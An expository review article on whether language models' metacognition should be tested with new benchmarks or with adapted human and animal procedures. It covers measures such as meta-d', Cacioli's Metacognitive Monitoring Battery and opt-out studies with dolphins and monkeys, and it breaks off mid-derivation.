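# Testing metacognition in AI systems: new benchmarks or existing human and animal tests

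## What metacognition is and how it can be tested

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own cognitive processes and the use of what one learns to control them. A student does both when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it, as does a witness who declines to identify a face because she is unsure. Psychologists have studied this ability in people since the 1960s and in other animals for about three decades. Since about 2023, researchers have also looked for it in large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some adopt psychologists' existing tests, while others think AI needs new ones.

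The developmental psychologist John Flavell wrote of "metamemory" in 1971 and soon coined "metacognition" on the same pattern (Georghiades, 2004). In 1979 he defined it as "knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena". For Flavell this was knowledge about minds, so a child too young to attribute thoughts to anybody could not have it. *Metacognition*, an encyclopedia entry by Proust (2025), contrasts this view with a tradition that grew out of work on feedback loops. A feedback loop compares the present state with the desired one, acts on any mismatch and compares again, which requires much less than knowledge about minds. The dispute is still open. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only if the subject also judges itself to be uncertain, while others accept a bare feeling of uncertainty, of the kind an infant or a monkey might have.

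### Two levels

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, turned the feedback idea into a model that experimenters could use. They divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back. When a student learns vocabulary, storing and retrieving the words is object-level work. Her sense of how well she has learned a word is monitoring, and her decision to keep studying it or move on is control.

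Monitoring and control can exist without each other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power to change it, and another that acts without any feedback. More commonly, a system has both, but its monitoring is poor. In one experiment they report, experimenters told students to study each item until they were sure they could recall it, and the students then recalled 49%. If the students followed the instruction, their control worked, because they stopped when they felt ready, but their feeling of readiness was wrong. Judgments about oneself can also be consistent but inaccurate. In some of Nelson and Narens's own early experiments, people judged which items they would later recognise and gave nearly the same judgments when asked again, but those judgments had almost no power to predict which items they recognised.

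*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the framework to 20 language models. After each answer, the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on being right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by an average of 39 percentage points. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers across five tasks, although it scored 100% on four of them.

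Keeping every answer is consistent with monitoring without control, as Cacioli suggests. But a system with no monitoring would also keep every answer, so the keep-or-withdraw responses cannot distinguish the two cases.

AI researchers often use the term more loosely than this. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition for language models, and many papers that call it metacognition when a model simply reflects on its output and revises it. If a model rewrites an answer after a user points out the mistake, it has changed its behaviour, but the user did the monitoring.

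### Accuracy, calibration and consciousness

A high score on a task doesn't guarantee good metacognition. In Cacioli's results, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 ranked first of 19 models for accuracy but ninth for selectively withdrawing its wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. Cacioli calls the two rankings largely inverted. That seems too strong, since the correlation between the two scores was 0.16, which suggests they were nearly unrelated rather than opposed.

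Task accuracy limits how well people can judge their own answers. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the example of a person who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so the person can't tell which ones. For the same reason, a person will seem to have better metacognition on an easy task than on a hard one. Researchers who want to compare subjects of different ability therefore need a measure of metacognitive efficiency, which is the quality of confidence judgments relative to task performance. Fleming and Lau calculate it by dividing meta-d', a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, by d', the matching measure of task performance.

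Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. It is easy to confuse with metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau give the case of a woman who answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly, rating every correct answer as 90% likely to be right and every error as 80% likely. Her calibration is bad because her average confidence is 86%, far above her score. Her sensitivity is excellent, since anyone who knew her habits could sort her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly. A man with the same score who says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but his ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check, and no correction would change that. The woman's problem is metacognitive bias, a general tendency to be too confident, which a simple correction to her ratings would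 fix.

Metacognition is also distinct from consciousness. Fleming and Lau point to patients with a form of blindsight who get a "hunch" that a stimulus is present while denying that they see anything. The hunch can guide their confidence correctly without any visual experience. Conversely, a person who vividly hallucinates a target will be confident and wrong, and will score badly on metacognitive sensitivity despite the rich experience. *Metacognition in Humans and Animals*, a review of the animal research, concludes that consciousness is "consistent with, but not required by" what animals had shown by then. Passing a metacognition test likewise wouldn't establish that a language model is conscious.

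### What the behavioural tests have in common

Behavioural tests of metacognition use different materials but share a structure. The subject does a first-order task for which the experimenter knows the right answers, and the questions vary in difficulty so that the subject gets some wrong. The subject also makes a second response, usually after answering but sometimes just before, which should vary with success on the task.

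The second response can take many forms. People usually rate their confidence. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, by the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming, describes a dolphin that could press a third lever to get an easier trial and macaques that could bet on their choice or take a small guaranteed snack. It also describes IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which computed a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to buzz. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let language models either answer a question or hand it to a teammate. A request for a hint can also serve as the second response.

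Scoring starts from a table of four counts. In this invented example, a subject answers 100 questions and may withdraw any answer.

| | Keeps the answer | Withdraws the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (60 answers) | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong (40 answers) | 16 | 24 |

The subject withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Cacioli calls the difference, 50 percentage points, the withdraw delta. Of the 70 answers that remain, 54 are right, so accuracy on the kept answers rises from 60% to 77%. If the subject had withdrawn 30 answers at random, it would on average have withdrawn 18 right and 12 wrong answers, giving a withdraw delta of zero and leaving accuracy at 60%.

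A positive difference is evidence that the second response tracks success, but it doesn't show how the subject does this. Long questions may be harder than short ones, so a subject could produce a positive difference by withdrawing its answer to every long question, without consulting its own state. Experimenters call a feature like length a surface cue, and much of the argument about particular tests is about whether they have ruled out such cues. Verbal reports can also be misleading. Nelson and Narens describe a person who feels sure of two plausible answers but may give only one. She may report low confidence because the other answer could be the correct one. They recommended treating such reports as a student of optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need measuring.

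The timing of the second response also matters. A subject can judge its chances before it answers or assess its answer afterwards, and it may be good at only one of these. Of the models Cacioli tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing its errors, but when it could ask for a hint or decline before answering, it answered 98.6% of the questions directly.

### When it pays to decline

In an opt-out test the subject may decline a question for a smaller but safer payoff. Whether declining is sensible depends on the payoffs, and the exact rule takes only a few lines. Let a correct answer earn *r*, let a wrong one cost *c*, and let declining earn a sure payoff *s*. If the subject's chance of being right is *p*, the expected payoff from answering is

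*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

and the payoff from declining is *s*. Answering is better when the first amount is larger than the second. Gathering the terms in *p* gives *p*(*r* + *c*) > *s* + *c*, and so the subject should answer only if

*p* > (*s* + *c*) / (*r* + *c*).

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and declining earns nothing. Then *r* = 1, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, and the threshold is 1/2, so the subject should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 3/4.

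Ordinary accuracy benchmarks set both *c* and *s* to zero, so the threshold is also zero and the best policy is to answer every question. Never declining under this scoring does not show that a model lacks monitoring. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a subject can gain by declining only if the payoffs put the threshold above 25%.

One of Cacioli's tasks has explicit payoffs of 1 for a correct direct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining. Leaving aside the hint option, which earned half credit, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%. DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of the questions, which would be the right policy only if its chance was below 25% on nearly all of them, yet one sample question asks for the chemical formula of water. The model scored 0.253, almost exactly what a program that declined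 every question would earn.

The rule assumes that the subject understands the payoffs and wants the highest average return, which may not be true of real subjects. A cautious subject will decline questions that it should answer. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of monitoring, so experimenters look at which questions the subject refuses. Nelson and Narens report that people under the influence of marijuana give more wrong answers when they try to recall facts, and that climbers at high altitude on Everest gave fewer. The rate of correct recall did not change in either case. They attribute both results to a shift in the threshold for saying an answer aloud.

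### What people mean by a new benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. People who call for a new one can mean at least four different things, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from failing to distinguish them.

A new benchmark may mean a new paradigm, or experimental procedure. For example, researchers can alter a language model's internal activations and then ask the model whether anything has changed, which would be impractical with a human volunteer.

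A new benchmark may use new items in an old test procedure. Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw question comes from a 1996 procedure by Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then decided which answers to volunteer. The 524 items are Cacioli's, and some concern made-up words such as "blicket".

New scoring methods are a separate need. Liu and colleagues point out that measures from signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that produced meta-d', usually need a restricted set of possible responses or an outside judgment of what counts as correct. These measures are hard to apply to an essay or a long piece of advice.

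A new benchmark also needs new comparison groups, whereas human tests often come with norms. Nelson and Narens, for example, collected norms for 300 general-information questions. Cacioli tested no people and leaves the comparison with humans to later work, so researchers can use the battery to rank models against one another but not to compare them with people.

Cacioli's battery therefore has new items and scoring but uses an old basic procedure. Researchers who want to reuse psychology's tests and those who want benchmarks made for AI could both cite it as an example of their approach. Separating these meanings leaves three views.

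One view is that existing tests will transfer to AI systems, because psychologists long ago learned to test animals without relying on verbal reports. Ackerman's games adapt that approach to AI models, whose descriptions of themselves may only repeat what humans have written.

Another view is that AI needs its own benchmarks. This argument draws on the narrow and disconnected set of tests that Liu and colleagues describe. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) puts it into practice with Introspect-Bench, a benchmark meant to separate a model's knowledge of itself from what an outsider could infer.

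The last comes from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), which argues that a test must require privileged access, meaning information about the model's own state that the input alone does not supply. It also argues that, even in such a test, behaviour cannot establish self-monitoring without evidence from inside the model.

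## The case for reusing human tests

One argument for reusing human tests on AI is that psychologists have spent decades using them to study how well people judge their own answers. They know what the tests measure in people and many of the ways the results can mislead. The statistics separate how well a subject's confidence tracks whether its answers are correct from its overall confidence and its skill at the task. Most of the tests consist of questions and short answers, so a language model can take them in writing with little change.

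Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, make the statistical case for reusing human tests. They argue that almost all earlier studies of whether language models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones used scores that also depend on how good the model is at the task. Psychologists developed meta-d' to deal with this problem, and Servajean and Servajean want AI researchers to adopt it, under its existing name, wherever the task allows. They complain that one study of language models used a closely related method under a different name, which hid the connection between the two fields.

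### Ratings, predictions and withheld answers

The simplest procedure is the confidence rating, in which a person answers a question and then rates how sure they are, for example on a scale from 0 ("not confident at all") to 4 ("highly confident"). *Building worlds of your own*, a paper on metacognitive bias, counts such retrospective ratings among the most widely used methods. Researchers can collect the same rating from a language model by adding one line to the prompt.

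In other procedures, people predict their own memory performance. In a judgment of learning, a person studies material such as word pairs and predicts how likely she is to recall it later. In a feeling-of-knowing judgment, she has failed to recall something and predicts whether she would recognise it. *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?*, a review of research with patients, explains that researchers can score such predictions for sensitivity and bias.

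Judgments of learning are harder to transfer to a language model. They depend on partial forgetting, which happens in people as time passes. A model given a list of word pairs in its prompt can usually still read the list during the test, and if the experimenter deletes the list, the model has nothing left to recall. A very long list might restore some of the difficulty, but the model would then be predicting how well it can search a text rather than remember it.

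The procedure that AI researchers have borrowed most directly lets people withhold answers. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, start with a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. These two goals need separate scores, one for quantity and one for accuracy. If five people were present and the witness names three of them, her quantity score is 60%, but her accuracy is 100% because everything she said was right. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75% while her quantity score stays at 60%. When people have to answer every question, the two scores are always equal, so a forced test can't show how well people choose which answers to give.

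In Koriat and Goldsmith's earlier experiments, the option to withhold answers improved accuracy by 61% to 89% when people had to recall words and by 15% to 38% when they had to recognise them. Koriat and Goldsmith also varied the incentives. Some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer but lost all their winnings if they volunteered a single wrong one. A quarter of them made no errors, although the group as a whole gave fewer correct answers. In most studies, paying people to remember more doesn't make them do so, but it can make them more careful about what they report.

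In the full procedure, people answer every question, rate their confidence in each answer, and then decide which answers to volunteer. This lets the experimenter assess monitoring (whether confidence follows correctness) separately from control (whether volunteering follows confidence).

### From four counts to an efficiency score

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and may withdraw any answer.

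| | Keeps the answer | Withdraws the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (70 answers) | 56 | 14 |
| Wrong (30 answers) | 12 | 18 |

It withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, so its withdraw delta is 40 percentage points.

The withdraw delta is easy to understand, but it depends on how willing the system is to withdraw anything. Type 2 d' is an attempt to remove that influence. "Type 2" means that the judgment concerns the system's own answers, whereas a type 1 judgment concerns the question. Keeping a right answer counts as a hit and keeping a wrong one as a false alarm. Here the hit rate is 56/70, or 0.80, and the false-alarm rate is 12/30, or 0.40. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and type 2 d' is the distance between the two positions:

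*z*(0.80) − *z*(0.40) = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.09

If the system becomes more reluctant to withdraw and keeps 95% of its right answers, but its type 2 d' is still 1.09, it will keep about 71% of its wrong ones. The withdraw delta falls from 40 points to 24, although the system separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

Fleming and Lau nevertheless advise against type 2 d'. The formula assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. That can't be true if the evidence behind the original decision follows bell curves. In a two-choice task, the subject picks one option when the evidence falls above a cut-off and the other when it falls below. The cut-off splits each bell curve of evidence into a right part and a wrong part, and neither part is a bell curve. As a result, type 2 d' can change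 with the subject's general level of confidence.

Experimenters can avoid assuming bell curves by using several levels of confidence. With a four-point scale, they first treat ratings of 2 and above as "confident", then 3 and above, then only 4, and compute a hit rate and a false-alarm rate each time. Plotting these pairs of rates gives a curve. The area under it, known as AUROC2 or AUC2, is 0.5 for a subject whose confidence is useless and 1 for one whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. However, AUROC2 still rises when the task gets easier.

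Meta-d' accounts for task difficulty by comparing the subject with an ideal observer, which judges its answers with all the evidence it used to produce them. Suppose the 100 questions each had two options and the system favoured neither. Its 70% accuracy then corresponds to a d' of 2 × *z*(0.70), or about 1.05. An ideal observer with that d' who kept 80% of its right answers would keep about 62% of its wrong ones. The system kept only 40%. To match the system, an ideal observer would need a d' of about 1.93, which is the system's meta-d'. Dividing 1.93 by 1.05 gives an M-ratio of about 1.8.

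Most subjects score lower than this. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence judgments reflected all the evidence behind the decisions, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost. A ratio of 1.8 suggests that the system had more evidence when it judged its answers than when it gave them. This can happen when people notice a slip just after pressing a button. It might also happen with a language model, because a follow-up question gives it another round of computation with its answer available. Another possible explanation is that the theory behind the calculation may not fit the task.

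### How the measures perform in people

Until recently, psychologists mostly assumed that these statistics worked as intended. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of them on existing data from two-choice perceptual tasks, such as deciding whether a display contained more X's or O's.

Rahnev first spoiled the data by lowering confidence one point on some right answers and raising it one point on some wrong ones. All 17 scores fell. In one dataset, altering 2% of the trials cut the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98. Rahnev concludes that the measures are valid, but only in a narrow sense. The test shows that they respond to the link between confidence and correctness, whatever produces that link. If a subject based its confidence on the length of the question, spoiling the ratings would lower its score too.

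The M-ratio was mostly independent of task performance. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, meta-d' rose by about 2.5 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by about 0.2, so dividing by d' removes most of the influence of performance and slightly overcorrects. The M-ratio was also only approximately independent of metacognitive bias. When Rahnev recoded the same ratings to look more confident, it rose by about 0.3 standard deviations.

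Reliability was the weak point. Rahnev compared scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials and found an average correlation of 0.86 with 100 trials, but only 0.42 with 50. Reliability from one day to another was much lower. For the M-ratio, it was 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.16 with 50, while for task performance it was 0.84 with 400. These figures come from a single dataset of 70 people, so they need repeating. If they hold, the M-ratio can compare conditions within an experiment but is a poor way to rank individuals, and ranking is what people usually want from an AI benchmark.

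Rahnev still found no measure clearly better than the M-ratio and recommends it as the default, with at least 100 trials per person and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. He warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 shows lost information or a ratio above 1 shows extra information, since mixing easy and hard questions can also shift the ratio. The ratio becomes unstable when d' is close to zero, and Rahnev excluded anyone whose accuracy was below 60% or above 95%.

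Large amounts of data are easier to collect from models than from people. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, notes that the usual way of estimating meta-d' needs many ratings, and offers a statistical method that pools information across a group. Someone testing a language model can ask more questions instead. That reduces the noise in a single score, but it doesn't show whether the model would get the same score on another occasion. The human figures don't show this either, because people's performance varies from day to day, while a model's parameters stay fixed between tests.

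### The statistics applied to language models

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". After each answer, they rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The first task had 20,000 trials and the others 10,000 each.

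Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the models' confidence carried a good deal of information about their accuracy, but less than an ideal observer would have extracted. Results on the missing-"the" task show why the correction for task performance matters. GPT-5 was much better at the task, with a d' more than twice that of either rival, but it was not clearly better at judging its own answers. Its M-ratio was higher, but Servajean and Servajean judged the difference too uncertain to count as practically meaningful.

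They also ran a test of control, which resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's use of incentives. They warned the models in the prompt that giving one of the two answers carried a high risk, and all three models became less inclined to give it. A good decision-maker would too, but it would switch mainly on the questions where it was unsure. A change in the overall tendency to give an answer doesn't by itself show that the model used its uncertainty about each question.

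Two-choice tasks suit the theory, but people mostly ask language models open questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-d' has no meaning for open questions. Calculating it requires a d' for a choice between two alternatives, and a model that answers with the name of a river hasn't made such a choice. A researcher could treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but d' and meta-d' would then come from the same table, and their ratio (the M-ratio) would be close to 1 whatever the model did. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio this way.

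The replacement comes from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

*I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

Here *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and *I* is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example of 70 right and 30 wrong answers, *H* is 0.88 bits. Knowing whether the system kept or withdrew an answer reduces this by 0.11 bits, so the score is about 0.12. The formula works for questions of any form.

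Cacioli used it on four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two sets of factual questions. The confidence signal was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. On the main set, scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Counting only the half of each model's answers with the highest probability raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 74% and Gemma's from 63% to 80%. This is similar to the gain people make when they may withhold answers.

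In human tests, though, the person decides what to withhold. Here the experimenter read a number from inside the model and set the cut-off. The result therefore shows that the model contains useful information, but not that it can act on it. Cacioli describes log-probability as a measure of fluency and does not claim that a high score means the model knows what it knows. The experiment keeps psychology's way of thinking about confidence but has no rating, two-way choice or meta-d'. This counts against the idea that language models can take the human tests unchanged.

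### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli's battery, released in April 2026, follows the human procedure more closely. It has 524 items across six tasks, each modelled on an established line of psychology research.

| Task | What the model does | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Generalises from examples with made-up words | 98 |
| Metacognition | Judges claims and rates its confidence | 90 |
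| Social cognition | Works out what people mean or believe | 116 |
| Attention | Chooses between competing readings of a passage | 60 |
| Executive functions | Compares numbers and switches between tasks | 88 |
| Help-seeking | Answers, asks for a hint or declines | 72 |

The keep-or-withdraw and bet questions follow every answer in the first five tasks. Twenty models took every item once, with no memory of the other items, for a total of 10,480 trials. Cacioli registered the analyses of the first five tasks in advance. The help-seeking task was exploratory and was added later for a hackathon.

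Cacioli sorts the results into three profiles. The five models that kept at least 95% of their answers show "blanket confidence", and only DeepSeek R1 shows "blanket withdrawal", which means keeping 10% or fewer. "Selective sensitivity" requires a withdraw delta of at least 15 points, and eight models averaged more than that, from Gemma 3 12B at 21 points to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 39. The other six fit none of the profiles on average, though GLM-5 missed selective sensitivity by less than half a point. Moving the thresholds by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models, which is hard to reconcile with Cacioli's claim that the thresholds lie on a "stability plateau".

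Cacioli links the profiles to the states that Nelson and Narens thought possible. Blanket confidence could mean either monitoring without control or no monitoring at all. Koriat and Goldsmith's full procedure could distinguish the two, because people rate their confidence before they decide which answers to volunteer. A model that rated its wrong answers lower but still kept those answers would be monitoring without control. If its ratings were the same for right and wrong answers, there would be no sign of monitoring. The battery's general procedure skips the rating step, but Cacioli plans to add graded ratings.

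The model also has no stated reason to withdraw an answer. Koriat and Goldsmith told their participants the penalty for an error. Cacioli's sample questions, "KEEP or WITHDRAW?" and "BET or NO_BET?", don't mention any stakes. If a model responds as though wrong answers carry no penalty, its best policy is to keep every answer. Cacioli accepts that the keep-or-withdraw question may measure response style as much as monitoring.

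Cacioli suspects that DeepSeek R1 withdraws its answers by default because the long chain of reasoning it writes before answering raises enough doubts. Cacioli doesn't interpret this as control without monitoring, the opposite case, though it looks like it. Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen model kept nearly all its answers.

The learning task contains six items designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Cacioli calls this maximum confidence on maximum failure. It is a concern for anyone relying on these models, but it isn't necessarily a failure of metacognition. An ideal observer judges its answer from the evidence that produced it, so it will also be confident and wrong if that evidence is misleading.

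#### Accuracy and selective withdrawal

As noted earlier, the battery's data don't support Cacioli's claim that the rankings by accuracy and by withdraw delta are inverted. But Cacioli also had evidence from the study of four small models, which found a complete inversion in which the most accurate model had the least informative confidence. The battery paper presents this agreement between two different methods as a sign that the inversion is real.

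Cacioli no longer claims the second finding, that accuracy and informative confidence are inversely related. In July 2026 he published a corrected version of the study after discovering a fault in the program that marked the answers. The program often rejected correct answers given in longer sentences, which penalised the wordier models. It rejected 53% of the answers that human markers accepted from one model, and 26% from another. After the correction, the correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and to zero on the other. The finding that accuracy is a poor guide to how selectively a model withdraws its errors still stands.

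Even the ranking by withdraw delta may not accurately rank systems by metacognitive sensitivity. In the worked example above, a system's delta dropped from 40 points to 24 only because it became more reluctant to withdraw. Differences in reluctance could also explain some of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the models below it.

#### Differences between tasks

Only eight of the 20 models kept the same profile in all six tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a withdraw delta of 8 points in the learning task and 93 in executive functions. Cacioli points out that people's metacognition also varies between domains, and says human research predicts the modest consistency between tasks (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect). But noisy measurement would also lower the consistency. Five of the six tasks have fewer than 100 trials, the minimum Rahnev recommends, and Sonnet's accuracy in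 executive functions implies that its 93-point delta is based on two errors. Cacioli acknowledges that some of the variation may be noise and lists repeated testing as future work.

The same caution applies to the results on model size. In the metacognition task, larger GPT-5.4 models had higher withdraw deltas, larger Qwen models had lower ones, and the Gemma models hardly differed. Cacioli concludes that no single rule about size holds for all families. This conclusion seems safe, although the largest Qwen model was a coding model, so size was not the only difference.

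#### Withdrawing and asking for help

In the help-seeking task, the model decides what to do before it answers. Across 20 models, Cacioli found a correlation of 0.17 between the share of questions a model answered directly and its withdraw delta in the other tasks. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.29 and 0.57, so Cacioli relies more on individual cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both withdrew errors selectively but answered nearly all the help-seeking questions directly. Cacioli concludes that both models monitor themselves but don't regulate what they do in advance.

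The payoffs, this time including the hint, suggest a simpler explanation. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right on its own and *q* its chance of being right with a hint. The expected payoffs are

- *p* for answering directly,
- *q*/2 for taking the hint, which halves the credit for a correct answer,
- 1/4 for declining.

Since *q* can't be more than 1, the hint is never worth more than half a point, so a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, however good the hint is. If the hint would raise its chance of being right to only 80%, it should answer directly whenever *p* is above 40%.

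Sonnet scored 0.910 on this task, which means it got about 92% of its direct answers right. GPT-5.4 scored 0.837, or about 84% right. For models this accurate, answering directly is the best policy on most questions, so even a model that monitored itself perfectly would do it nearly all the time. Sonnet made about six errors. If it had foreseen them all and asked each time for a hint that gave away the answer, it would have gained half a point per question, or three points out of 72. Its behaviour is close to optimal under these rules and provides almost no evidence about whether it can regulate itself.

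The comparison with the withdraw delta has another problem. The delta measures which answers a model withdraws, while the direct-answer rate measures only how often it answers directly. Cacioli avoids using the hint and decline rates as the main measure because general caution could drive them. But the direct-answer rate is what remains after hints and refusals, so caution affects it just as much. Gemma 27B, for instance, answered only 36% of the questions directly. Cacioli describes it as regulating without monitoring well, but it may just be cautious. Testing this would require checking whether it asked for help on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

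Different payoffs would make the task more informative. If a wrong direct answer lost three points and a hint guaranteed a correct answer worth half a point, answering directly would be the better choice only when the model had a better than 87.5% chance of being right. Even a model as accurate as Sonnet would then lose points by answering everything directly, unless it was nearly certain of every answer.

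## The case for reusing animal tests

Many human tests of metacognition rely on people's reports about themselves, but a language model's reports may only repeat what people write. Animals can't give such reports, so in animal tests the subject shows doubt through a choice that affects its reward. The same tests could suit language models.

Psychologists have already used procedures developed for apes and monkeys to study human infants, as Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, requires a task that the experimenter can score and a second behaviour that correlates with success on it. Human tests have the same basic structure, and neither requirement depends on species or language. Hampton adds that the correlation is most convincing when the experimenter controls what the subject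 knows, for example by withholding the information on some trials. That is easy with a language model, since the experimenter can invent a fact and include it in only some of the prompts.

### Declining, betting and looking

The first animal experiment on metacognition, which J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995, tested a bottlenosed dolphin called Natua. Half the tones he heard were at 2,100 Hz, and the rest were between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. He had to touch one paddle for the 2,100 Hz tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle earned no food but replaced the trial with an easy one. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reports that his threshold, where he could no longer tell the lower tones from the 2,100 Hz tone, was about 2,080 Hz. He used the third paddle most at around 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the 2,100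 Hz tone.

Natua also slowed down and wavered on hard trials, whereas on easy ones he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated how much he hesitated, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch much as his use of the third paddle did.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead of hearing. Two monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out of a set. Hampton lengthened the wait until their accuracy fell between chance and perfection. After the wait, but before the set appeared, a monkey could accept the test and earn a favourite food if it was right, or decline and get a less desirable food for certain. On other trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on compulsory ones.

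The compulsory tests solve a problem with opt-out designs. When an animal declines, the experimenter never learns whether it would have been right, so two of the four counts needed for scoring are missing. Compulsory tests, mixed in at random, show how accurate the animal is across all trials, and the missing counts follow from that. Let *F* be accuracy on compulsory tests, *A* accuracy on accepted tests and *a* the share of optional tests that the animal accepts. Its accuracy on the tests it declined would have been

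(*F* − *a* × *A*) / (1 − *a*).

Suppose a monkey gets 70% of compulsory tests right, accepts 60% of optional ones and gets 85% of those right. At the compulsory rate, it would pass 70 out of 100 optional tests if it took them all. It accepts 60 and passes 51, so it declines 19 tests it would have passed and 21 it would have failed. It therefore declines 70% of the tests it would have failed and 27% of those it would have passed. The difference, 43 percentage points, is the same kind of score as Cacioli's withdraw delta.

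In a 2007 study, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on their answers in perceptual and memory tasks. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an arctic fox, describes the memory task. A monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before it learned whether it was right, it touched an icon for high or low confidence. A high bet earned a better outcome than a low one if the choice was right and a worse one if it was wrong. The monkeys bet high more often when they were right. They had first learned to bet in the perceptual tasks and continued to do so in the memory task. In a separate experiment, other monkeys learned to request hints instead of solving problems by trial and error.

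According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically take many hundreds of trials to begin using an opt-out response strategically. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter avoided this long training in 2001 by testing whether subjects would look before choosing. They hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the subject and sometimes behind a barrier. The subject could choose only one tube but could first bend down and look through them. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went, and rhesus monkeys later did the same. However, three of the six chimpanzees and one of the three orangutans did not fit the pattern, because they looked more than they needed to.

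The time an animal is willing to wait for a reward can serve as a graded measure of its confidence, without any words. In an experiment that Adam Kepecs and colleagues published in 2008, rats sorted mixtures of two odours and then had to wait for their reward. They were willing to wait longer when their choice was more likely to be right. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also fired at rates that fitted a mathematical model of confidence.

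### Avoidance without self-monitoring

The objection that shaped the field is that an animal may avoid hard stimuli simply because they have led to bad outcomes. Natua's own experimenters, Smith, Beran and colleagues, point out in *Animal Metacognition* (2009) that tones near his threshold mostly earned him penalty timeouts, so he may have come to dislike those tones and learned that the third paddle got rid of them. Many other experiments have the further weakness of rewarding the animal directly for declining, which gives it a reason to decline that is unrelated to doubt.

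Formal models show how little such behaviour requires. In a simplified version, a program stores a strength, *V*, for each paddle at each level of perceived pitch. After every trial, it moves the strength of the paddle it used a small step towards the payoff *r*:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

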